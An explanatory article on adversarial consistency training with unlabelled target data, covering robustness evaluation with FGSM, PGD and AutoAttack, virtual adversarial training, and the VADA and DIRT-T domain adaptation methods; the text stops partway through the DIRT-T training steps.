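# Adversarial consistency training on unlabelled target data and its effect on robustness and accuracy

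## Target data without labels, and how robustness is measured

Adversarial consistency training trains a classifier on unlabelled inputs. For each input, it searches for a very small change that moves the classifier's prediction as far as possible, then adjusts the classifier so that the prediction moves less. Researchers use it to raise accuracy, because they expect a classifier with stable predictions around each input to be right more often. They also use it to defend against attackers, who can search for the same small changes to cause mistakes. A method can achieve one of these goals without the other.

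The technique matters most when labels are easy to get for one kind of data but hard to get for another. VisDA-2017, a public benchmark, has 152,409 synthetic images and 55,400 real ones from the same 12 object categories (Lo and Patel, 2022, *Exploring Adversarially Robust Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*). The synthetic images come with labels, but a person has to label each photograph. The experimenter therefore trains the model on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled photographs, then scores it on photographs using labels withheld from training.

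The synthetic images are the source domain and the photographs are the target domain. *DART* (Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2024) treats each domain as a probability distribution over input-label pairs. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the learner has complete pairs from the source but only inputs from the target, and must learn to classify target inputs. Most methods minimise the ordinary classification loss on source images plus a weighted extra loss that uses target images and needs no labels.

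Often that extra loss performs domain alignment, which makes the model's internal features for source and target inputs hard to tell apart. DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), which several later experiments build on, adds a small discriminator network that classifies features as source or target, and trains the rest of the model to produce features that make the discriminator fail. "Adversarial" here refers to this contest within the model, not to attacks on images. A bound by Ben-David and colleagues, restated by Wang and colleagues, is the justification for alignment. Target error is at most the source error, plus half a measure of the distance between the domains, plus the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on both domains. Alignment aims to reduce the distance. The last term can't be computed without target labels, and researchers usually assume that it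 is small.

Another option is to use pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions treated as true labels during training. Their accuracy depends on how accurate the model is.

The consistency penalty is a loss that grows with the difference between the predictions on an input and on a perturbed copy. In its adversarial form it takes the worst perturbation δ within a size limit ε:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

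Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the model assigns to the classes. KL divergence measures how much one such list differs from another and is zero only when they are equal. If the model gives "bus" 0.9 and "truck" 0.1 on a clean photograph, and 0.6 and 0.4 on the perturbed copy, the divergence is about 0.23, whether or not the vehicle is a bus. Virtual adversarial training, the subject of the next section, finds δ from the model's own prediction in this way.

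The penalty measures how much the predicted probabilities change, not whether the predicted class changes. In the example, "bus" remains the top class, yet the penalty is 0.23. A move from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 changes the predicted class, but the penalty is only 0.0008. The average penalty can therefore be low even when small perturbations would change many predictions, if those predictions are close to a decision boundary.

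### Budgets and attacks

The size limit ε, called the perturbation budget, has little meaning without a norm and a pixel scale. The most common norm is the infinity norm, which caps the change to each pixel value separately. An 8-bit image stores values from 0 to 255, and many papers rescale them to between 0 and 1, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 on the original scale. Lo and Patel give their budget as 3, which must refer to the 0–255 scale, because on the 0–1 scale it would let an attacker replace the whole image. Wang and colleagues use 2/255 for their main results and 8/255 for additional ones. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that papers typically test only at 8/255, and it tests at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 to show the decline as the budget grows.

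Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Checking every perturbation is rarely feasible for a deep network, so experimenters run an attack and measure the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The measured share is an upper estimate of robust accuracy because an attack can miss a perturbation that causes an error.

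The simplest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It computes how the loss J changes with each pixel, given the label y, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta=\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

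If the loss were linear in the pixels, no perturbation within the budget would raise it more than moving each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. The loss would rise by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, so tiny changes add up over many thousands of pixels.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) accounts for the nonlinearity of real networks by taking many smaller steps of the same kind. It starts at a random point within the budget, recomputes the gradient after each step, and brings any pixel that has moved beyond ε back within the limit. Madry and colleagues made PGD the standard attack with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They ran it from 100,000 random starts around individual examples and argued from the results that a model that withstands PGD should withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone.

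One undefended model shows how much the choice of attack matters. Lo and Patel trained DANN on VisDA-2017 without any defence and measured 73.2% clean accuracy. Accuracy fell to 21.2% under FGSM and to 0.9% under PGD with the same budget and only three steps. The model has practically no natural robustness, though a reader who saw only the FGSM result might have credited it with some.

AutoAttack exists because many published defences had this problem in a less obvious form. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), combining two self-tuning versions of PGD with FAB and Square Attack. The settings are fixed, so an evaluator cannot weaken the attack by choosing them badly. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks, since different attacks often succeed on different images.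 Square Attack also needs no gradients, which guards against gradient masking. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes this as a failure in which a defence hides the gradients an attack would follow but leaves the weakness in place. When Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models, robust accuracy fell in all but one case, often by over 10 points, as *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts.

AutoAttack was still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robustness, when *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) appeared in September 2026. Its result is an upper estimate of a model's robustness, because another attack may find more adversarial examples. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench therefore lists the best known figure for each model beside the AutoAttack one.

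### Splitting robust error

Every target image falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model classifies the unperturbed image correctly and whether some perturbation within the budget can change the prediction.

| | No perturbation flips the prediction | Some perturbation flips it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the clean image | a | b |
| Wrong on the clean image | c | d |

The letters are shares and add up to one. Clean accuracy is a + b. Robust accuracy is a alone, since an attacker can spoil the images in b and need not touch those in c and d. Robust error is everything else:

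$$\underbrace{b+c+d}_{\text{robust error}}=\underbrace{(c+d)}_{\text{clean error}}+\underbrace{b}_{\text{correct but flippable}}$$

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) state this identity in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, calling the two parts natural error and boundary error. Their method, TRADES, minimises a smooth substitute for the two parts.

Measuring clean error requires true labels, and so does measuring b, because b covers only correct predictions. The share of all predictions that a perturbation can flip, b + d, can be measured without labels by comparing the model's predictions before and after the perturbation. The main theorem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) bounds robust error by this share, which unlabelled data can reduce, plus the usual bound on clean error from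 labelled data.

If a model has 70% clean accuracy and an attacker can flip 10% of its predictions, its robust accuracy is between 60% and 70%. It is 60% if all the flippable predictions are correct and 70% if they are all already wrong. If the attacker could flip 50% of predictions, the range would be 20% to 50%. The upper limit would be 50% because robust accuracy can't exceed the clean accuracy or the share of predictions the attacker can't flip.

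The flippable share is also measured with an attack, and an attack that misses perturbations underestimates it. The ceiling of 70% holds however weak the attack was, but the floor of 60% holds only if 10% is the true share. The 70% is itself uncertain when the target has no labels. Zhai and colleagues assume that labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution, but in domain adaptation the labels belong to synthetic images, and accuracy on those may be a poor guide to accuracy on photographs. If all we know is that 10% of predictions on the photographs are flippable, robust accuracy is at most 90% and could be zero.

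A constant classifier that predicts "bus" with the same probabilities for every photograph has a consistency penalty of exactly zero, because no perturbation changes its output. With 12 equally common classes, it is right about 8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues give an example where a constant classifier has lower robust error than the most accurate classifier. They cut a line into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. The most accurate classifier has 0% clean error but 100% robust error, because a perturbation can move any point across a boundary. A classifier that labels everything "positive" has 50% clean error and 50% robust error.

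The penalty is therefore useless alone, and every method in the following sections pairs it with something that depends on labels. Even this pairing guarantees little on the target data. A sufficiently flexible network could classify every synthetic image correctly but put every photograph in one class, and the penalty on the photographs would be zero.

The penalty also does not detect less extreme failures. If the model classifies a photograph of a truck as a bus with the same high probability under every perturbation, the photograph adds nothing to the penalty and the error remains. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) makes the same objection to TRADES, whose penalty pulls the clean and perturbed predictions together whether or not the clean one is right. In the terms of the table, training may move images from d to c, which lowers the penalty without changing either accuracy.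 Clean accuracy can rise only if the decision boundary moves so that misclassified images fall on the correct side, and the penalty contains no information about which side is correct.

### Reading the reported numbers

The set of allowed perturbations includes no perturbation at all, so true robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, though reported robust accuracy occasionally does. On one Office-Home task (drawings and photographs of household objects), Lo and Patel report a model with 42.5% clean accuracy and 43.0% under a black-box attack, which is designed on a substitute network because the attacker has no access to the real one. The perturbations evidently corrected a few more predictions than they broke, which shows that the attack was weak. White-box attacks, where the attacker has the model's parameters, give the figures that matter for robustness.

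Attackers in these tests also receive the true target labels, as Lo and Patel state. This gives them little advantage, even in a setting defined by the lack of labels. When the model classifies an image correctly, its prediction is the true label, so an attacker could use that prediction instead. The attacker has nothing to gain on a misclassified image, because it already counts as an error. The experimenter does need the labels, to count the correct predictions.

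Robustness results depend on which target images are used for evaluation. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) points out that earlier adaptation papers often measured accuracy on the same target images that the method had trained on. Although training never used those images' labels, this accuracy does not show how the model performs on new images. For robustness, the gap between training images and new ones could be large. Zhai and colleagues cite a model trained with standard adversarial training, which uses perturbed labelled images, that withstood attack on almost 100% of its training data but less than 60% of the test data. The gap may differ for unlabelled images, but minimising a consistency penalty on particular images can lead to the same kind of overfitting. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the target images into training,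 validation and test sets.

However, they choose their settings with a small labelled validation set from the target, and they say their results are therefore an upper bound for anyone without such a set. Using target labels this way is common, and it means the results are not fully unsupervised. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) lists papers that tuned on one labelled target example per class and others that used 1,000 labelled examples. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) finds that most papers it discusses select their final model by its accuracy on labelled target data.

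Choosing a model with target labels improves accuracy considerably. Ericsson and colleagues tested six adaptation methods on 21 pairs of domains. Models chosen with target labels averaged 69.9% accuracy, those chosen by the best label-free criterion averaged 66.3%, and a model without adaptation averaged 63.5%. More than half of the apparent gain from adaptation therefore came from using target labels to choose the model. For every method, fewer than half of the saved models beat the unadapted baseline.

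Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, found a similar loss in medical imaging, across more than 80,000 trained models. Choosing models without target labels lowered accuracy by 6.4 points on average and by up to 10.6. These figures understate the loss, because they rely on the best label-free criterion for each task, which the study needed target labels to identify. Both studies concern clean accuracy, but robust error includes clean error, so anyone selecting a robust model without labels faces the same difficulty. *Tune it the Right Way* (2021) recommends that papers at least report how they chose their settings and the range they searched, and publish the code for it.

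Attacks are still chosen and run using a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) follows it, and the checklist recommends adapting the attack to the defence, using several kinds of attack, and verifying that each has run long enough to converge. Lo and Patel add some simple checks. Multi-step attacks should reduce accuracy more than single-step ones, white-box attacks more than black-box ones, and larger perturbation budgets more than smaller ones, and accuracy should drop to zero when the budget is unlimited. A model that fails one of these checks probably has masked gradients. *Auto-ART* cites work in which TRADES, which uses a consistency penalty, also masked gradients under certain combinations of batch size, penalty weight and learning rate.

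## Virtual adversarial training: finding the worst perturbation without a label

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) made the adversarial consistency penalty fast enough to compute at every training step. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues introduced it in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) and gave a fuller account in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). They designed it for semi-supervised learning, where only a few training examples have labels and all examples come from the same distribution. VADA and DIRT-T, described in the next section, use VAT for domain adaptation, where the labelled and unlabelled examples can come from different distributions.

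Adversarial training on labelled images looks for the change that most reduces the probability of the true label. For unlabelled images, VAT uses the model's current class probabilities as a "virtual" label instead. Miyato and colleagues argue that these probabilities should be close to the truth when there are many labelled examples. This argument is weakest when labelled examples are scarce, which is when people turn to semi-supervised learning.

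The full training loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{\text{labelled}}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;+\;\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{\text{all }x}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+r_x)\big),\qquad r_x=\arg\max_{\|r\|_2\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(x)\,\|\,p_{\hat\theta}(x+r)\big)$$

The first part is the usual classification loss on the N_l labelled examples. The second is the consistency penalty, averaged over all N inputs, labelled and unlabelled, and multiplied by a weight α. Here θ denotes the model's parameters and θ̂ their current values, which the update treats as constants. The budget ε limits the Euclidean norm of r, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A perturbation can therefore change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

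### Finding the direction

The fast gradient sign method chooses a perturbation using the gradient of the loss at the clean image. This doesn't work here because the two predictions are identical at r = 0, so the KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

For small perturbations, the second-order term decides the direction:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r)\big)\approx\tfrac12\,r^{\top}Hr$$

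H, the matrix of the divergence's second derivatives with respect to r, describes how steeply the divergence curves upwards in each direction. Among perturbations of a given length, the divergence is largest along u, the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue λ₁. The worst perturbation is therefore approximately εu, and the penalty is approximately ½ε²λ₁.

Computing u directly would take too much computation. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so H has more than nine million entries for each image, and the computation needed to find its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of values. VAT uses power iteration instead. It starts with a random direction d, multiplies it by H and rescales the result to length 1. The multiplication scales each component of d by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the component along u grows relative to the others.

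Power iteration needs the product Hd but not H itself, and a finite difference supplies that product:

$$Hd\approx\frac{\nabla_r\mathrm{KL}\big|_{r=\xi d}-\nabla_r\mathrm{KL}\big|_{r=0}}{\xi}=\frac{\nabla_r\mathrm{KL}\big|_{r=\xi d}}{\xi}$$

The second gradient is zero, so one round of power iteration takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, with ξ set to a tiny number (10⁻⁶ in the 2017 experiments).

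One round was enough in practice. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Miyato and colleagues measured test errors of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% with one, two and four rounds. They infer that λ₁ was much larger than the next eigenvalue, but warn that this may not be true of other models and datasets. Having few classes also makes the search easier. The divergence depends on r only through the class scores, so with ten classes at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues are non-zero, and one multiplication by H removes the components of the random start along the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are zero. With two classes, only one eigenvalue is non-zero, so one round finds u exactly, up to its sign.

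A training step runs as follows:

1. Compute p(x) for each image in the batch and store it as a constant.
2. Draw a random direction d of length 1 for each image.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the stored p(x) and p(x + ξd), and backpropagate to the pixels to obtain a gradient g.
4. Set r = εg/‖g‖.
5. Compute the KL divergence between the stored p(x) and p(x + r), and backpropagate to the parameters, treating r as a constant.
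6. Add α times this gradient to the gradient of the labelled loss, and update the parameters.

Step 4 of the algorithm printed in the 2017 paper omits ε, although the preceding equation includes it. Anyone who copied the algorithm literally would use perturbations of length 1, regardless of the budget they chose.

Because the clean prediction stays fixed, the update pulls the perturbed prediction towards it, which has the same effect as training on x + r with p(x) as a soft label. The perturbation also depends on the parameters, but in 2015 Miyato and colleagues found that its derivative with respect to them was so volatile that including it made the penalty ineffective. They got better accuracy by ignoring that derivative, and better still by also fixing the clean prediction. With one round of power iteration, an update takes three backward passes instead of the usual one.

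### A two-class example

For example, a model with two inputs might give class 1 the probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = 3x₁ + 4x₂ is the logit. The decision boundary is the line z = 0. The worst perturbation points along the weights (3, 4), whose length is 5, so with ε = 0.1 it is ±0.1 × (3, 4)/5 = ±(0.06, 0.08). This moves the logit by 0.06 × 3 + 0.08 × 4 = 0.5.

For an input on the boundary, the probability of class 1 moves from 0.50 to 0.62, and the penalty is about 0.031. For an input at logit 3, a perturbation towards the boundary reduces the probability from 0.95 to 0.92, and the penalty is 0.0066. The penalty is almost five times as large on the boundary.

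Miyato and colleagues derive a second-order formula for this kind of model, ½σ(z)(1 − σ(z))ε²‖w‖², where w is the weight vector. It gives 0.031 on the boundary and 0.0056 at logit 3. The true penalty at logit 3 is 0.0066 towards the boundary and 0.0049 away from it, but the formula gives the same value for both directions. VAT doesn't distinguish between them either, so the sign of its perturbation depends on the random start, and about half the time it uses the direction with the smaller penalty.

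Training can reduce the penalty by moving the boundary away from the inputs, or by shrinking the weights so that probabilities change more slowly everywhere. The size of the penalty does not determine which happens. The penalty is largest for an input exactly on the boundary, but there the pushes towards the two classes cancel out on average, and only the pressure to shrink the weights remains. At logit 1, a perturbation towards the boundary lowers the probability of class 1 by 0.109, and one away from it raises the probability by 0.087. Each update pulls the perturbed prediction back to the clean one, so the correction is larger for the perturbation towards the boundary and, on average, the boundary moves away from the input. The labelled loss limits how far the weights can shrink, because it is lower for confident, correct predictions on labelled examples.

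Moving the boundary away from inputs raises accuracy only under the cluster assumption, that inputs form dense groups and each group belongs to one class. A boundary through the middle of a group has many inputs close to it, so its total penalty is higher than that of a boundary in the gap between groups. Miyato and colleagues demonstrate this with eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in two dimensions. After ten updates the boundary still cuts through the data, but it later settles in the gap. Each group takes its class from the labelled points inside it.

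Miyato and colleagues note, however, that in the 2015 experiments, shrinking all the weights or training with random noise can also produce a low penalty if either is applied strongly enough, but this lowers accuracy.

### Random noise of the same size

Comparing predictions on x and on x plus random noise would be simpler and need no search, but the penalty would be much weaker in high dimensions, where a random direction is almost perpendicular to the worst-case direction u. If r has length ε and a random direction in n dimensions, its squared component along u averages ε²/n. With two inputs, the average penalty under random noise is half the worst-case penalty. With 3,072 inputs and a weight vector still of length 5, random noise typically moves the logit by about 0.009 instead of 0.5, and the average penalty on the boundary is about 0.00001, compared with 0.031 in the worst case. The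 noise would have to be 55 times as long to have the same effect. With ten classes, the average penalty under random noise is at most 9/3,072 of the worst case, or about 0.3%, as long as the second-order approximation holds.

Miyato and colleagues tested this by training models with random perturbations in place of adversarial ones. They tuned the size of the noise separately. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they tried lengths of up to 50 for the noise but only up to 5 for VAT, so random noise could make up for its poor direction with greater length, but it still did worse. With all 60,000 labels, the test error was 1.11% without either penalty, 0.84% with random noise and 0.64% with VAT. With only 100 labels, it was 6.81% with random noise and 1.36% with VAT.

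Random perturbations may do worse than VAT's because they make the training gradient noisier. Miyato and colleagues tested this on MNIST by averaging the gradients from nine random perturbations at each update and tuning the penalty weight. This reduced the gradient noise to about VAT's level early in training, but the error was still higher than VAT's. They conclude that most of VAT's advantage comes from penalising the most sensitive direction. Random noise large enough to have an effect in that direction also distorts the image in thousands of others.

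### Results with few labels

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits. Miyato and colleagues trained on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images out of 50,000 and 1,000 labelled SVHN images out of about 73,000, and used other training images without their labels. They reported these test errors:

| Network and training | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
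|---|---|---|
| Small, random perturbations | 8.41% | 18.56% |
| Small, VAT | 6.83% | 14.87% |
| Large, VAT | 5.77% | 14.18% |
| Large, VAT and entropy minimisation | 4.28% | 13.15% |
| Large, VAT, with shifted and flipped images | 5.42% | 11.36% |
| Large, VAT and entropy minimisation, with shifted and flipped images | 3.86% | 10.55% |

The flips apply only to CIFAR-10, since a mirrored digit is usually no longer a valid digit.

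In 2015, VAT had an error rate of 24.63% on SVHN with the same number of labels, compared with 43.21% for a similar network trained only on the labelled images. That experiment used a fully connected network on images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, so much of the later improvement probably came from convolutional networks and larger images.

On SVHN, temporal ensembling had an error of 4.42%, compared with 5.42% for VAT alone with similar image shifts. Temporal ensembling penalises differences between a model's prediction and a running average of its earlier predictions. VAT had a lower error than temporal ensembling only when combined with entropy minimisation.

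Entropy minimisation adds the loss −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ for each input, which is large for uncertain predictions and close to zero for confident ones. Each loss discourages a degenerate solution that the other allows. VAT's penalty alone allows a constant, undecided classifier, which entropy minimisation rules out. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the degenerate solution for entropy minimisation alone on two interlocking crescents of points. The network became extremely confident about every point by increasing its logits, and its boundary cut through the crescents and wove around individual points.

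The two-class model shows why VAT prevents this. Suppose an input lies 0.05 from the boundary, half the perturbation budget. Its logit is 0.25, and its penalty is about 0.031. If training multiplies the weights by ten, the model becomes much more confident about the input and its entropy falls, but the worst perturbation now takes the logit from 2.5 to −2.5, and the penalty rises to 2.1. For an input 0.6 from the boundary, the same change raises the logit from 3 to 30, and the penalty nearly disappears. A model trained with both losses can therefore be confident about an input only if the boundary is more than ε away.

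### The perturbation size and the robustness test

When ε is small, the penalty term is approximately ½αε²λ₁, so scaling α has the same effect as scaling ε². Miyato and colleagues therefore kept α at 1 and tuned only ε.

The perturbation size ε that gives the best accuracy need not be small. On CIFAR-10 it produced images described as "on the verge of total corruption". Oliver and colleagues used ε = 6 for CIFAR-10 and ε = 1 for SVHN, and attribute the difference to how they normalised the inputs. Their SVHN pixels ranged from −1 to 1, so a perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over 3,072 values would change each by about 2.3 on the 0–255 scale. They decorrelated the CIFAR-10 pixels, so a perturbation of length 6 has no fixed equivalent on that scale. Neither value of ε can be compared directly with the 8/255 used in the robustness literature, which limits each pixel separately.

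Suzuki and Sato (2020), in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*, point out a problem with any choice of ε. If two images of the same class are more than 2ε apart, the penalty does not ensure that the model classifies them alike. But if ε is too large, some perturbed images cross into another class, and the penalty then pushes the model towards the same prediction on both sides of a true boundary. They instead search over transformations such as shifts, resizing and colour changes, which can alter many pixels considerably without changing the class. VAT is the special case in which the only transformation is added noise.

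The accuracy results are a poor guide to resistance to attack, and the 2017 robustness test was narrow. Miyato and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks, one with VAT and one without, generated virtual adversarial examples from each, and tested both networks on both sets. At perturbation lengths around 1, where the damage is visible but a person can still recognise the image, the VAT network made far fewer mistakes, including on examples designed against it. At larger lengths, it changed its predictions more often than the other network, which Miyato and colleagues consider a more natural response to an image that no longer resembles the original.

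This is evidence of robustness to the kind of perturbation VAT trains against. The examples came from VAT's own procedure, which relies on a second-order approximation around the clean image and does not search further after stepping to the full length ε. The test did not include PGD, which might find errors that this procedure misses. Later studies used VAT as a baseline under stronger attacks, and the section on adversarial training with unlabelled images covers their results.

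### Stronger baselines and unlabelled images of other classes

Oliver and colleagues tested whether the gains in accuracy persisted in a fairer comparison. They ran VAT and its rivals on the same network and gave each method, including training on labels alone, 1,000 tuning trials. Training on labels alone gave errors of 12.83% on SVHN and 20.26% on CIFAR-10. VAT reduced these to 5.63% and 13.86%, and adding entropy minimisation reduced them to 5.35% and 13.13%, the lowest errors of any semi-supervised method they ran on that network. Entropy minimisation added less than one point to VAT's large gain of about seven. This addition was smaller than in most of the 2017 comparisons, and a practitioner with few labels would struggle to detect it. Oliver and colleagues estimate that measuring a model's error to within one point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 labelled validation images.

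Labelled data from another dataset was more useful than unlabelled data on CIFAR-10. The same network had an error of 12.0% without using any unlabelled images when it was trained first on ImageNet, a large labelled collection of photographs, and then on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels. ImageNet shares many classes with CIFAR-10, which probably helped. A preliminary attempt to do the same for SVHN gave no convincing results.

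Oliver and colleagues' most important experiment for domain adaptation tested what happens when the unlabelled images contain classes that the labelled ones do not. Models learned to classify CIFAR-10's six kinds of animal from 400 labels each. The unlabelled images always came from four classes, and the researchers varied how many of the four were animals. At the greatest mismatch, all four were vehicles. All the semi-supervised methods lost accuracy as the mismatch grew, and adding unlabelled images could leave a model less accurate than training on labelled images alone. The researchers did not retune the methods for each level of mismatch, and say that doing so might narrow the gap.

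This is probably because none of the model's classes is correct for a truck. VAT still trains the model to make stable predictions around each truck image, and entropy minimisation trains it to make confident ones, so the boundaries between animal classes probably shift to accommodate trucks. The result doesn't carry over directly to domain adaptation, where the classes are usually the same but the kind of image differs. It shows that unlabelled data can do harm when it differs from the labelled data, even if the method works well when the two match.

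*Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Image Classification with Distribution Mismatch*, a 2022 survey, also reports considerable performance losses when the labelled and unlabelled data come from different distributions. The problem may depend on the method, since *RealMix* (2019) reports improving on a baseline trained only on labelled data, even with a significant mismatch. Researchers were still working on the problem in October 2026, when *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) appeared.

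The 2017 and 2018 error rates are now out of date. *Multimodal Deep Generative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Imbalance* (2026) describes how methods that combine several strategies improved on consistency penalties and pseudo-labels used separately. The best-known example is FixMatch, from 2020, which uses a confident prediction on a slightly altered image as a pseudo-label and trains the model to make the same prediction on a heavily altered copy. *MTSSL* (2026) cites successors including FreeMatch, which adapts the confidence threshold during training, and AdaMatch, which extends the approach to domain adaptation.

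VAT is still used as a component of larger systems. *Advancing Real-World Parking Slot Detection with Large-Scale Dataset and Semi-Supervised Baseline* (2025) applies it to a network's internal features instead of the pixels, in a system where a student model learns from a teacher model's predictions. Earlier work computed the perturbation from the teacher alone, but the student is sometimes better than the teacher early in training, so this version chooses which of the two to use.

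## VADA and DIRT-T: moving decision boundaries away from target data

Miyato and colleagues designed VAT for labelled and unlabelled images of the same kind. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2018) applied it to domain adaptation in two stages. VADA (virtual adversarial domain adaptation) trains on labelled source images and unlabelled target images, combining VAT with domain alignment and entropy minimisation. DIRT-T (decision-boundary iterative refinement training with a teacher) continues from the VADA model using only target images. Both stages rely on the cluster assumption and are meant to move the decision boundary into the gaps between groups of target images.

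### How alignment can mix up the classes

Domain alignment makes source and target features hard to tell apart, but it doesn't control which target images end up beside which source images. Suppose the source images are synthetic, the target images are photographs, and each set is half trucks and half buses. A feature extractor could map synthetic trucks and photographed buses to one point, and synthetic buses and photographed trucks to another. The two domains would then have identical feature distributions, but a classifier that labelled every synthetic image correctly would label every photograph wrongly.

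Shu and colleagues prove that such solutions exist when the extractor can compute any function and the domains share no images. Alignment then does not tighten the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, which includes a distance between the domains. That distance is large if two classifiers can agree on source images while disagreeing on target images. With an unlimited extractor, two classifiers can both match source and target features perfectly, agree on every source image and disagree on every target image, so the distance stays at its maximum. Real networks are more limited, which probably helps explain why alignment often works anyway.

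Unequal class proportions cause errors even with a less flexible extractor. Suppose half of the synthetic images are trucks but only 10% of the photographs are. If the extractor produces the same distribution of features in both domains, a classifier that labels every synthetic image correctly must label half of the photographs as trucks. At least 40% of the photographs are then mislabelled.

In one of the experiments, a network trained only on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, classified 82.4% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly. Adding alignment lowered the accuracy to 68.3%.

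Shu and colleagues also aligned MNIST with SVHN, as source and target, with the discriminator attached to different layers. Attaching it to a later layer leaves more of the network free to match the domains. When they moved it two layers later, the estimated divergence between source and target features fell from 0.486 to 0.012, and source accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 97.0%, but target accuracy fell from 60.3% to 40.0%. Someone without target labels would see a much better match with little loss of source accuracy, and would probably choose the worse model.

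### The VADA loss

VADA minimises

$$L_y(S)+\lambda_d L_d(S,T)+\lambda_s L_v(S)+\lambda_t\big[L_v(T)+L_c(T)\big]$$

where S stands for the source images, T for the target images, and the λs are weights.

L_y is the usual classification loss on the source images, and the only term that uses true labels. L_d is the alignment loss:

$$L_d=\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{S}\ln D(f(x))+\mathbb{E}_{T}\ln\big(1-D(f(x))\big)$$

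Here f(x) is the image's features and D(f(x)) is the discriminator's probability that the image came from the source. The loss is 0 if the best discriminator is always right and about −1.39 if it can only guess, so minimising it makes the domains harder to tell apart.

L_v is the VAT penalty, which VADA can apply to both domains, and L_c is the entropy minimisation loss, averaged over the target images.

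Entropy minimisation moves the boundary only if the predicted probabilities change gradually. When they do, a boundary through a dense group leaves many images with uncertain predictions, and the easiest way to make those predictions confident is to move the boundary into a gap. If the probabilities can change abruptly, a flexible network can give two very similar photographs different, confident predictions while the boundary still cuts through the group, as with Oliver and colleagues' crescents.

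VAT penalises such abrupt changes, so the network can satisfy both terms only by keeping the boundary more than ε away from the images.

The classifier can also satisfy both by confidently labelling every photograph a bus, and the source loss may not prevent this. Alignment discourages it, because if all the photographs had the features of buses while the synthetic images had those of 12 classes, the discriminator could easily tell many of the synthetic images from photographs.

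No term in the loss prevents the model from swapping two classes on the target data. A model that labels every truck in the target photographs as a bus, and every bus as a truck, can still have features that match across domains, confident and stable predictions, and perfect source accuracy. VADA depends on the source labels to start the model with better target predictions than these.

Collapse also occurred in practice. When Shu and colleagues adapted MNIST to SVHN without normalising the images, entropy minimisation quickly led to a degenerate solution, so they had to leave out the entropy term during VADA and restore it in DIRT-T.

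The weights also varied by task. The target weight λ_t was 0.01 or 0.1, the alignment weight λ_d was 0.01 or zero, and the source VAT weight λ_s was 1 or zero. The alignment weight was zero in both directions between CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another set of small photographs, so VADA used no alignment on those two tasks.

### DIRT-T: refining the model without the source

VADA looks for one classifier that suits both domains, but the best classifier for photographs may make mistakes on synthetic images. In that case, the source loss holds the boundary in the wrong place for the target. Shu and colleagues assume that the boundary then cuts through groups of target images. DIRT-T therefore drops the source images, and alignment with them, and minimises

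$$\lambda_t\big[L_v(T)+L_c(T)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_T\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_{n-1}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\theta_n}(x)\big)$$

The last term compares the predictions of two models on the same unperturbed image. The teacher, with parameters θₙ₋₁, is an earlier version of the student, with parameters θₙ. Training runs as follows:

1. Start from the VADA model and keep a frozen copy as the teacher.
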